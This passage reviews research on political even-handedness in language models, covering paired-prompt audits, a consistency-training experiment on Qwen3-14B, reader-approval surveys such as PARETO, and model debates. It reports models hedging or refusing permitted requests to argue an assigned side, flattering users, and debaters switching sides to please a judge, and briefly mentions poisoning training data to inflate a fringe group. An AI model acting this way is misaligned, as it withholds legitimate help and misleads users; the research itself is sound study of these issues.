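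The name "helpfulness consistency" is slightly misleading. The judge scores each answer alone and the scores are averaged, so a model that helped only the left would get 50%, the same as a model that half-helped everyone. The measure reflects how willing a model is to argue the position it is assigned. Only the sentiment score can reveal a gap between the sides.

Phan and colleagues also ran Anthropic's public test on some of the same models. GPT-5.5 was the judge for the results below.

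| Model | Even-handedness (Anthropic's test) | Helpfulness consistency | Sentiment consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 72.8% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 76.3% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 64.3% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 78.8% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 71.5% | 25.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 87.6% | 47.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | – | 82.9% | 31.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score about 90% on one test of fairness and about 40% on another. Much of the gap probably comes from the grading criteria. Anthropic's grader checks whether both sides got comparable help, while the sentiment judge can mark a pair down for any of 38 techniques. Anthropic had warned that adding more dimensions makes it less likely that any model will count as even-handed.

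Anthropic's test compares two sides of the same topic, while Phan and colleagues make the same request about two different subjects, such as the faults of Islam and of Christianity. Honest accounts of those faults would differ, so some of the missing 60 points may reflect real differences between the subjects.

The choice of grader may have widened the gap further. In an appendix, Anthropic compared grades from GPT-5 and Claude on 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only said that the issue was complex, or one answer was clearly more persuasive than the other. Claude failed such pairs. If GPT-5.5 grades as leniently as GPT-5 did, some of the pairs behind those 90% scores contain the imbalances that the sentiment judge was meant to detect.

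A pair with slight bias still earns partial credit, so a sentiment score of 40% does not mean that 60% of pairs were badly slanted. The score also does not show which side benefited, because bias toward either side lowers it by the same amount.

### How the wording of the request changes the result

Of the five wordings, "Argue that…" is the most relevant to a debater with an assigned position. The table compares it with the vaguer "Tell me how good [or bad] X is". Each cell gives helpfulness first and sentiment consistency second.

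| Model | "Argue that…" | "Tell me how…" |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.5% / 71.0% | 75.1% / 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.0% / 51.8% | 53.6% / 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.6% / 43.0% | 38.9% / 44.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% / 43.0% | 63.7% / 39.2% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 92.1% / 29.8% | 63.4% / 12.8% |

All five models were more helpful when the request clearly assigned a side, and Claude's score more than doubled. Claude will often give a hedged overview if asked how bad capitalism is, but it will usually make the argument if told to argue that capitalism is bad. Four of the five models also became more consistent in their rhetoric. Models therefore look somewhat fairer as debaters than the averages suggest, though a sentiment score of 43% means that much of the language is still uneven.

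Anthropic instructs Claude to be even-handed in a passage of the system prompt it uses on its website. Phan and colleagues added that passage to Opus 4.7 and ran the test again. Sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average of the two hardly changed. Claude became more balanced mainly by arguing less, and many answers went from fully helpful to partly helpful.

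Newer models are not reliably better either. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, had the highest sentiment consistency of any Claude model in the comparison, at 48.6%, but its helpfulness was only 24.4%, which looks like the uniform caution described above. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on both measures. Helpfulness among OpenAI's models fell from 86.8% for GPT-5 to 50.8% for GPT-5.2, then rose to 76.3% for GPT-5.5.

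### Training for consistency

Phan and colleagues then tried to train the bias out of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model. Their method, Political Consistency Training, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. They took topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, kept about 500 with a clear left–right divide, and wrote two sets of 500 prompts.

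The helpfulness set contains questions for the model about how good or bad a particular left-wing or right-wing position is. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 5, and the reward ranges from −4 for a refusal to +2 for a direct and thoughtful answer.

The sentiment set asks neutral questions, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each question, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro write two reference answers, one as a secret left-wing activist and one as a secret right-wing activist, both pretending to be neutral. The judge places the model's answer between these two on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is balanced, and separately scores its helpfulness from 0 to 2. The two scores are converted into points and multiplied to give the reward.

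The researchers multiplied the points so that balance couldn't make up for a lack of content. The next table uses the published point values, and its column of sums shows what the scores would have been if the researchers had added the points instead.

| Answer | Balance points | Help points | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced but useless | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Balanced fence-sitting | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
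| Helpful with a strong slant | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Helpful with a slight slant | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Helpful and balanced | 4 | 3 | 7 | 12 |

Adding the scores would give a useless answer 4 of 7 possible points just for being balanced, and would give a fence-sitting answer the same score as a helpful one with a slight slant. Multiplying them gives a useless answer zero and a fence-sitting answer only a third of the maximum.

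Training improved the model on every measure of consistency:

| Measure | Qwen3-14B before | Qwen3-14B after |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness (Anthropic's test) | 82% | 98% |
| Refusals (Anthropic's test) | 4% | 0% |

A 14-billion-parameter model therefore had higher averages than any of the much larger public models in the comparison. The training prompts closely resemble some of the test prompts, which probably helped. The rise on Anthropic's test is better evidence that the improvement carries over to other prompts, because that test's prompts are worded very differently. On "Argue that…" alone, however, Grok 4.1 Fast beat the trained model on both measures, 99.5% to 96.1% for helpfulness and 71.0% to 60.5% for sentiment.

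The training also changed the model's own policy choices. Before training, Qwen3-14B chose between pairs of American policy proposals much as a Democratic politician would. Afterwards, its choices were closer to the centre, though still on the Democratic side. Phan and colleagues had not aimed for this shift, and they caution that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus position.

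Their definition of balance depends heavily on the reference answers. If Gemini writes less convincingly as a secret conservative than as a secret progressive, the midpoint between the two answers leans left, and the trained model learns to lean left too. Of the four models the researchers checked as possible writers, Gemini, Claude and Grok produced clearly different left and right versions at least 94% of the time. GPT-5.5 would have been a poor choice, because its versions were hard or impossible to tell apart for 55.4% of topics. No human wrote or labelled any reference answers, and Phan and colleagues suggest trying that next.

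### Beyond American party politics

Both audits rely mainly on American disputes. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) studies the 2026 election in Sweden, which has eight parties in parliament. Six models wrote about 107 proposals, such as adopting the euro or lowering the age of criminal responsibility. Most of the proposals came from online questionnaires that match voters with parties. The researchers combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks and presented it neutrally, as a good idea and as a bad idea. This produced 148,302 requests in Swedish across the six models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the answers by the side they took.

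| Model | Followed requests to argue for | Followed requests to argue against | Neutral form: proposals with mostly balanced answers | Neutral form: proposals with mostly one-sided support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 93.2% | 97.0% | 9 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.8% | 99.3% | 43 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.6% | 98.9% | 31 | 21 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 99.3% | 22 | 31 |
| ChatGPT | 83.3% | 98.0% | 77 | 2 |
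| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.9% | 97.5% | 11 | 38 |

The models usually take the side a user assigns, but all six did so more reliably when arguing against a proposal than when arguing for it. This is not a left–right bias, because the list includes proposals from both directions, such as raising petrol tax and lowering income tax. ChatGPT failed to support the proposal in about one in six of the requests that told it to, so in a debate the side defending the motion could have a higher risk of getting a hedged speech. Wording the motion as "adopt the euro" instead of "keep the krona" would then shift that risk to the side that favours the euro.

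These figures measure only which side a speech supports. A speech counts as following the request if it mostly supports the assigned side, even if it is poorly argued or includes caveats.

The models' behaviour varied much more when they had no assigned side. ChatGPT gave mostly balanced answers on 77 proposals, while Grok gave mostly one-sided support on 50. No model mostly opposed any proposal, perhaps because the neutral requests weren't entirely neutral. Bruinsma and colleagues give the example of an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already invites support.

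Grok's scores differed most from the others'. On a scale from −2 (complete opposition) to +2 (complete support), it scored +1.22 on requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged −0.03. On introducing a third legal gender, it scored −0.46 and the other five averaged +0.83.

The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The party measure is also rather imprecise, because the questionnaires recorded every party as agreeing or disagreeing, with no neutral option. A model that always wrote balanced text would therefore be one or two points from every party on every issue, and the distances to the Social Democrats, between 1.45 and 1.52, are in that range. By contrast, Bruinsma and colleagues cite an earlier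 study with a similar design in which every model leaned towards the US Democrats, so a result about American parties may not apply elsewhere.

A model's explanations can also be biased without taking a side. Han (2026), in *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations*, compared pairs of questions that differed only in the group they asked about, in settings such as workplaces, hiring and security checks. When asked why colleagues might judge a woman in a workplace conflict as lacking emotional control, a model attributed the judgment to the colleagues' bias, citing the stereotype that women are too emotional. When asked the same about a man, it attributed the judgment to his own behavior, saying that he openly showed anger.

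The difference may be justified if colleagues really do judge women more harshly. To find out what was driving it, Han used three versions of each question:

1. The surface version names the groups, such as a Black or a White employee whom colleagues keep interrupting in meetings.
2. The structural version removes the names and describes the circumstances, such as a role whose holder has less authority by default.
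3. The conditional version restores the names and adds evidence for or against a particular explanation.

In 12 of 32 sets of questions with GPT-5.1 and 11 of 32 with GPT-5-mini, the answers differed when the question named the groups, but the difference shrank when it described only their circumstances. In these sets, the names themselves may have triggered a stock response, and comparing only the questions that name the groups overstates how robust the difference is. In the remaining sets, the extra versions of the questions did not change the overall conclusion, which for some sets was that the answers differed little to begin with.

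Paired tests that change only a name, including most of those by Phan and colleagues, correspond to Han's first version. Han's results suggest that around a third of such comparisons could look different after a closer check, but the study was small and did not involve assigned positions.

### Graders, prompts and unequal subjects

Nearly all of these results depend on one model judging another's writing. In Anthropic's check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual pairs when judging even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The models' greater consistency is useful in a test with thousands of essays. But two models trained on similar text can share a blind spot, and if they do, their agreement is weak evidence that their judgments are correct. Human readers are needed to judge whether supporters of each side would accept the essays.

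The scoring instructions can matter as much as the grader. Han scored the same set of GPT-5.1 answers in three ways. An older method found the largest differences when the questions named the groups, while two newer methods found them in other versions. On a handful of more controversial topics, changing the scoring method reduced the average surface difference from 1.25 to zero. Checks by human readers were inconclusive. A second reader broadly supported Han's interpretation in 8 of 20 cases and disagreed in 6. In the other 6, the score measured something different from what the readers saw in the text.

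Phan and colleagues partly address this concern by repeating their grading with four different judges. The trained Qwen model came first each time. The order of the six public models in that comparison, which left out Grok 4.1 Fast, changed with the judge, though by small margins. GPT-5.5 had the best average of the six with itself as judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro with Gemini as judge, and Mistral Medium 3.5 with Claude as judge. Such tests can detect a large improvement, but a difference of two or three points between models means very little. There is also little evidence that Anthropic's grader favours Anthropic's models, since Claude ranked Gemini and Grok above itself. The Swedish study was published before human checking of its classifier was finished.

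A second weakness is that the prompts are short and mostly calm, and the test ends after one answer. Real users get angry, reveal their politics gradually and push back. OpenAI's own test covers part of this, with about 500 questions that ask about each topic in five political variations, some of them emotionally charged, according to Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. However, Phan and colleagues note that OpenAI scores each answer separately and doesn't compare the help that each side receives.

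A small change in a prompt's tone can affect the results. Adding "Don't hold back!" to "Tell me how…" reduced GPT-5.5's sentiment consistency from 39.2% to 27.0%, but raised Grok 4.1 Fast's from 18.0% to 39.8%. Results from calm prompts may therefore overstate or understate a model's consistency on heated ones. A single answer also doesn't show whether the model can defend its case against an opponent.

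The most serious objection is that the matched subjects may actually differ. Phan and colleagues pair the streamer Hasan Piker with the far-right commentator Nick Fuentes, systemic racism with rugged individualism, and empathy with logic. It is unclear what equal treatment of empathy and logic would mean. If two public figures have done very different things, a model that described them equally harshly would mislead readers about at least one. Training a model to score well on such pairs could teach it false balance, which is one of the 38 techniques on the list.

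Phan and colleagues answer that one uneven pair doesn't prove bias, but if a model hedges on one side's subjects across dozens of topics, factual differences probably don't fully explain the pattern. This argument is reasonable if the factual differences cancel out across the 50 pairs, but nobody has shown that they do. Phan and colleagues also say that their training targets only the contested gap between left-wing and right-wing framings, not consensus positions.

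Using two sides of one motion avoids part of the problem. Essays for and against rent control draw on the same body of evidence, so a grader can check whether the model used the best evidence for each side, although the evidence may still favour one of them.

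## Surveys and human ratings: whether readers on both sides find the answers fair

The Stanford political economist Andrew Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that models often rate political bias differently than ordinary Americans do. Researchers have therefore also surveyed readers.

Most surveys of this kind cover the answers models give without being assigned a side. An arbiter would also have to write such answers, for example when summarising a dispute for the people involved.

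### Maximum equal approval

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposed defining neutrality as maximum equal approval. Readers approve of an answer if they say it fairly includes their view. Among the answers that both sides approve of at equal rates, the best is the one with the highest rate. Readers can approve of an answer even if they would prefer one that takes their side, so a landlord can approve of one that also gives the tenants' case. Stray compares this standard to Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which all the major participants in a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately.

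Stray rejects two simpler definitions. A model that never changed anyone's mind would have to withhold good arguments, and might lie to stop people from changing their minds. A model that "just presents the facts" would still have to choose which facts to present, and could mislead people even if all of them were true.

The definition can also be written in symbols. Let s₁(y) be the approval score that one side gives to answer y, and s₂(y) the score from the other side, both from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, P, if no other answer scores higher with one side without scoring lower with the other. The answer with maximum equal approval is the one on the frontier where the two scores are closest:

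y* = the y in P that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

Here are four invented answers to "Should the council cap rents?"

| Answer | Tenants (s₁) | Landlords (s₂) | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for a cap | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Case against a cap | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.34 | Yes |
| Overview of both cases | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Refusal to answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | No |

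The refusal has the smallest gap, but it is not on the frontier because both sides prefer the overview. The overview wins because it has the smallest gap of the three answers on the frontier.

The winner depends on which answers the survey includes. Without the overview, the case against a cap would have won with a gap of 0.34, although it is plainly one-sided. The best answer in a survey may also be much worse than one that wasn't included.

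### The PARETO study

In May 2026 a Berkeley team, including the definition's proposer, released PARETO, a dataset built to test the definition. The team recruited 7,434 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid surveys. Participants gave their own position on an issue, read a question and an AI answer, and said how much they agreed with seven statements, such as "This AI response is fair". Each participant did this for four answers, which produced 208,152 ratings.

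The 200 questions covered 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. Nearly all came from Reddit with light editing, and most leaned towards one side. One was "How does raising minimum wage to $15 an hour benefit anyone?"

Five models each answered every question in their default manner, using about 150 words. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced answer that condensed the two arguments into paragraphs of equal length. The table shows average agreement with "I approve of this AI response". Its last two columns show how often each answer was on the frontier and how often it came closest, of the eight answers tested, to maximum equal approval.

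| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% of issues | 10% of issues |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | – | 0% |
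| GPT-5.4, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

These scores are average ratings, not percentages of people. If the five response options are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, then 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree". On that scale, the balanced answers averaged slightly below "agree" among readers on both sides.

The two one-sided answers are the most relevant to debaters, because in them GPT-5.4 argued assigned positions. Conservatives rated the conservative case 0.74, and liberals rated the liberal case 0.75. This is good evidence that one model can satisfy both groups about equally in a short essay. It is weaker evidence that the essays were equally good, because readers may approve of almost any essay that supports their own view.

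Approval was only about six points lower on each side for the balanced answer than for a one-sided one. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, and the best answers on school vouchers and hate speech reached 0.70. But conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving money from the police to social services. The team attributes these drops to readers who disapproved of including the other side at all.

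Readers were also poor judges of fairness when an answer favoured them. On average, agreement that an answer was fair was at most 2% lower for balanced answers than for answers that took the reader's side. A developer would therefore learn very little by asking only one side whether an answer was fair.

Four of the five default answers did better with liberals, and GPT-5.4 had the largest gap. But most models did better with conservatives on school vouchers and hate speech. Grok had almost no gap on average, though it wasn't popular with either side. It did better with liberals on abortion and with conservatives on deportation, so its average makes it look more neutral than it was on many individual questions.

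Participants approved less of answers to charged questions than of answers to neutral ones, especially when they were rating the default answers. The effect could be larger in real use, because participants were judging answers to a stranger's question. Someone who has just typed an angry question about immigration may be less patient with a balanced reply.

Participants also explained what they liked or disliked, and a model sorted their comments by theme. Strong dislike was uncommon, at 4% of readings for balanced answers, 7% for default answers and 14% for one-sided ones. Among the comments from people who strongly disliked a balanced answer, 45% called it one-sided, even though it gave both sides equal space. Some of this is probably the hostile media effect, the tendency of people with firm opinions to see balanced coverage as biased against them. Another 20% called the answer unclear,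 and 10% objected to false balance. One participant wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

### The Washington Post test and earlier surveys

In June 2026 The Washington Post published a test based on the content of answers instead of readers' reactions. The newspaper queried six models through their programming interfaces, without personalisation and with a limit of 30 words per answer, according to AInauten News' *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). It then classified the arguments in each answer as left-leaning or right-leaning. Business Today gives these results for four of the models, whose versions The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies:

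| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Both sides | Only right-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, did so in 50%.

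GPT-5.5's 3% comes from a single exclusively right-leaning answer, so the test seems to have used roughly 30 questions. With that few, reclassifying three answers would move a model's score by about ten points. A change that size could not close the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but the difference between Claude and Grok in the first column is too small to be meaningful.

The Post's results put Gemini far ahead of Claude, but PARETO's readers saw almost no difference between them. The tests used different questions and model versions, but the word limits probably matter too. A model can include two arguments more easily in PARETO's 150 words than in the Post's 30, which barely leave room for both. The Post therefore measured which argument a model chooses when it has little space.

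Counting arguments also misses how a model presents them. One PARETO participant thought Claude was biased because it called the opposing view "deeply difficult to defend". A coder who only checked whether both views appeared could have counted that answer as balanced.

In both tests, OpenAI's model leaned furthest left of these four companies' models, and Grok came out near the middle on average. But the Post's figures show that Grok often got there by taking one side on some questions and the opposite side on others.

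In an earlier survey, Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models and asked more than 10,000 Americans which way the answers leaned (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Participants compared answers head to head and made 180,126 evaluations in total (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

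On 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. They rated the slant of OpenAI's models as four times that of Google's, with xAI's models the second most slanted. Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* reported that readers saw no slant in Gemini 2.5's answers on 21 of the 30 topics. When Hall's team repeated the survey with models available by late summer 2025, readers rated Grok the most left-leaning. A later version of Grok had almost no average gap in PARETO, so these rankings may go out of date within months.

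The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance, and readers then saw less bias and rated the answers as better. The neutral answers used more words such as "complex" and "careful", so tone may explain part of the improvement. Unlike a measure of slant, maximum equal approval can distinguish an answer that explains both cases well from one that only says the issue is complicated, provided readers on both sides prefer the fuller answer.

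### Approval as a standard of fairness

The main argument for judging fairness by readers' approval is that every standard of neutrality involves a choice that someone could dispute. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that a moderate view is itself a political position, and that saying nothing tends to help the stronger side. Refusing to answer treats both sides alike, but it can keep people from learning their rights. Presenting every reasonable view is more useful, but somebody must decide which views are reasonable. Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for approximations of neutrality and explain the drawbacks of each.

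Maximum equal approval is an approximation that surveys can test. Using it also respects disagreement, since no one has to decide which side is right. Stray argues that people who hold opposing opinions deserve equal respect even if their opinions are not equally good. A small group's approval counts as much as a large group's, which gives minorities some protection.

Whoever runs the survey still has to decide which groups count as sides, which is the same kind of power as choosing the options in a vote. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that could affect many people. An attacker could exploit this standard by planting text in a model's training data that makes a fringe group look larger than it is.

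One objection to relying on ratings is that people approve of answers that please them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of flattering answers 9% higher and trusted the model more. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that users rated an objective AI persona 3.66 for respect on average, and a heavily flattering one 4.47. But in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), perceived warmth was highest for answers that supported the user but remained balanced, and it usually fell when the flattery increased.

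Political answers may be less vulnerable to this problem. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest ratings for quality to answers that readers had judged unslanted. Some readers may have called an answer unslanted because they liked it, but the agreement across parties is encouraging. Under maximum equal approval, both sides rate the same text, so a model cannot score well by telling tenants one thing and landlords another. This protection is lost if a chatbot adapts its answer to each user.

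People may also approve of a neutral source and still choose a partisan one. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants could choose between a left-wing and a right-wing fact-checking bot. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-wing bot, and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-wing one. Neither bot was neutral, so the experiment does not show how many people would have chosen a partisan bot over a neutral one.

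The more serious objection is false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. In 2011 the BBC's governing body criticised the broadcaster for giving "undue attention to marginal opinion" on climate change, according to *A dangerous balancing act*. Hall gives an AI example from February 2024, when Google's Gemini did not answer whether Hitler had harmed society more than Elon Musk's memes had, and left the question to the individual.

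In an experiment in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, articles that gave false balance to climate change lowered readers' estimates of the scientific agreement on it. Explaining the technique to readers beforehand removed the effect. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) describes how journalists can instead give each position weight in proportion to its evidence. On whether vaccines cause autism, many opponents of vaccination would dislike the answer this principle produces, so aiming for equal approval from both sides could push a model away from that answer.

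Current models do not necessarily give in to pressure for false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with users who expressed scepticism about science, and none moved towards false balance. Llama asserted the scientific consensus almost three times as often when users were sceptical. But training a model to maximise approval from both sides could make it more likely to give in.

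The Berkeley team replies that it tested maximum equal approval on questions of value, such as "Do you favor carbon taxes?", rather than factual ones, such as "Is climate change occurring?" This restriction answers the objection for purely factual questions, because a model can state what the evidence shows. The team's approach is also narrower than Stray's original proposal, which allowed for giving a user who believed in a flat earth the best arguments for it.

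The restriction helps much less with policy questions such as rent control, which mix facts and values. Suppose the overview in the example above leaves out strong evidence that a similar cap reduced building. Adding that evidence raises landlords' approval from 0.66 to 0.72 but lowers tenants' approval from 0.68 to 0.58. Both versions are on the frontier, since each side prefers a different one. The approval gap is 0.02 without the evidence and 0.14 with it, so the rule selects the less informative answer.

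The team expects readers to prevent this by objecting when an answer misleads them or omits their side's best evidence. That may often work, but in this example the landlords' 0.66 already reflects their dissatisfaction, and the shorter answer still wins. PARETO measured approval and left the effect on accuracy for later research. Participants' comments give some reason for concern. Among people who liked a balanced answer, 13% praised its accuracy, compared with 24% for default answers, and 3% praised its use of evidence, compared with 10%. The 150-word limit left little room for evidence in either kind of answer.

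It would be safer to check the facts first. An auditor could require every answer to include the well-supported findings that matter most to the question, then compare approval only among the answers that do. The overview with the building evidence would then rank above the one that left it out, even though tenants preferred the second. Someone would still have to decide which findings were well supported. Hall considers this extremely difficult and wants developers to publish how their models decide when to state a conclusion and when to stay neutral.

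*DeliberationBench* (2026) compares how conversations with a model change people's opinions with how opinions changed in four American deliberative polls, in which small groups discussed policy proposals. This standard does not depend on whether readers like an answer, so a model could do well after telling tenants something they did not want to hear, if the same information had also changed minds in the group discussions.

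## Debates between models: how a model's own view affects the side it is given

Audits and surveys assess each answer alone, while a debate between models adds an opponent that can reply and a judge that names a winner. In the debates that Carro and colleagues ran, all four models did better when they defended their prior beliefs. But the judge was a fifth model, which may simply have shared those beliefs.

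### How the experiment worked

The team started with 300 questions that have no official answer. Most described a short scenario and asked which of two actions to take, such as whether a student taking an online exam should look up the answers. Fifty were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

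To establish each model's prior beliefs, the researchers asked it each question five times and took its most common answer. They then paraphrased the question and asked again. If any of the four models changed its answer, they discarded the question, which left 145 questions.

This procedure finds stable answers, but the instructions required each model to take a clear stance in at most 50 words, with no option to stay neutral. A model that would normally decline to choose was still recorded as having a prior belief. Models probably waver most on close questions, so discarding those with unstable answers likely left many questions with an obvious answer among the remaining 145. Carro and colleagues call their own method relatively weak.

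The models then argued under three sets of rules:

| Condition | What happened | Verdicts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous debate | Every pair of models argued both sides, and the judge read each debate in two orders. | 24 |
| Sequential debate | The first speaker chose a side, and the second speaker got the other. | 12 |
| Consultancy | Each model argued each side once, with no opponent. | 8 |

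Each debater gave three speeches of about 200 words, and the rules forbade conceding. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model than any of the debaters, gave all 6,380 verdicts across the 145 questions.

Before each sequential debate and each consultancy, one model chose its side after reading a fictional description of the judge. The researchers wrote these descriptions to conflict with the model's prior belief. For example, a model that had put duty above revenge read that the judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. The actual judge, Haiku, never received the description and had instructions to be objective.

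### Choosing a side and winning with it

When given a description of the judge, the models often abandoned their prior belief and chose the side that the judge would favour, which they rarely did without one. Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. The models' stated goal was to convince the judge, so switching was a sensible tactic and doesn't show that they had changed their answers.

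This result complicates the choice between assigning sides and letting debaters pick. Elasky and Nakasako, who trained models to debate, object to assigned sides because nobody should want to train a model to argue deliberately for wrong positions. But a debater that picks its own side may pick the side it thinks the judge prefers. A rule-setter could avoid both problems by having debaters choose before they are told anything about the judge.

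To compare the debaters, Carro and colleagues used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

In the simultaneous debates, o3 had a rating of 110.7, Claude 12.9, GPT-4o −35.3 and Gemini −88.3. With a 199-point lead over Gemini, o3 was expected to win 76% of their debates, and it won 80%. It won 69% of its debates against GPT-4o and 61% against Claude. Each pair argued both sides of every question, so an easy side helped both models in turn, and these figures are a reasonable comparison of skill under this judge.

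The researchers then treated each model as two debaters, one arguing for its prior belief and one arguing against it, and rated all eight. Every model had a higher rating when it argued for its belief. In the sequential debates, this difference was smaller for o3 and Gemini than for Claude and GPT-4o. Claude almost matched o3 when both argued for their beliefs, so o3's overall lead over Claude came mainly from debates in which they argued against their beliefs. A model's weaker rating therefore matters, as well as its average, to a user who plans to assign sides at random.

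Consultants also won more often when arguing for their prior belief, whether they had chosen that side or been assigned it.

By contrast, when GPT-5-chat rated argument quality, it more often preferred the arguments against a model's prior belief for clarity, relevance and use of evidence. For each question, it compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written for and against its belief, without being told which was which. It also judged the arguments against the belief slightly more aggressive, picking them as the less aggressive of the pair in 46% of comparisons.

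Human liars often tell longer and more elaborate stories, and Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel, though they doubt how far it applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that the less popular side needs more argument. For example, a debater defending a student who cheats in an exam has to supply evidence, because most people already think the student shouldn't cheat.

### A believer's advantage or a sympathetic judge

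The exam question also shows why the main result is hard to interpret. Carro and colleagues list it among the scenarios in which the models put honesty first, so all four probably said that the student should not look up the answers. If so, a model that defends cheating is arguing against its prior belief and also defending the side that most judges would reject. Having the models swap sides gives each a turn on the easier side, but it doesn't separate the effect of believing a side from the effect of that side being easier to defend.

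This seems to matter, because Haiku, the judge, usually picked the same answer to a question whichever model was defending it. On average, the answer it picked more often received 84.5% of the verdicts in simultaneous debates, 85.9% in sequential debates and 77.7% in consultancies. If Haiku had picked at random, those figures would have been about 58%, 61% and 64%.

The consultant argued for each answer in half of the consultancy sessions, so a judge who always believed the consultant would have scored 50%. Haiku, the judge, often stuck to one answer even when it had heard only the case for the other. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role, but they did not measure those beliefs.

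A small calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a debater's belief makes no difference to how well it argues. Suppose also that the judge picks its preferred answer 85% of the time, and that this answer matches the debater's belief on 90% of questions. The side that matches the belief then wins

0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78% of debates.

The 90% figure is hypothetical, but some agreement between the judge and the debaters is likely, because developers train these models in similar ways and one debater comes from the same company as the judge. If the judge's preferred answer matched the debater's belief on only half the questions, the same calculation would give 50% and the apparent advantage would disappear.

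If one side of a question has much better arguments, a fair judge will choose it almost every time, so a consistent judge isn't necessarily biased. The believed side's advantage therefore has three possible explanations: models may argue better for what they believe, the judge may share their beliefs, or that side may have the better case.

Questions where the debaters disagree would help distinguish these explanations. The table gives invented win rates for two models debating the same opponent on such questions.

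| Debater | Arguing "yes" | Arguing "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Model P, whose prior belief is "yes" | 70% | 40% |
| Model Q, whose prior belief is "no" | 60% | 50% |

"Yes" is the easier side for both models, perhaps because the judge agrees with it. P does ten points better than Q when arguing "yes", and ten points worse when arguing "no". An easy side raises a whole column and greater general skill raises a whole row, so neither can produce this pattern. If the two rows were identical, belief would have made no difference.

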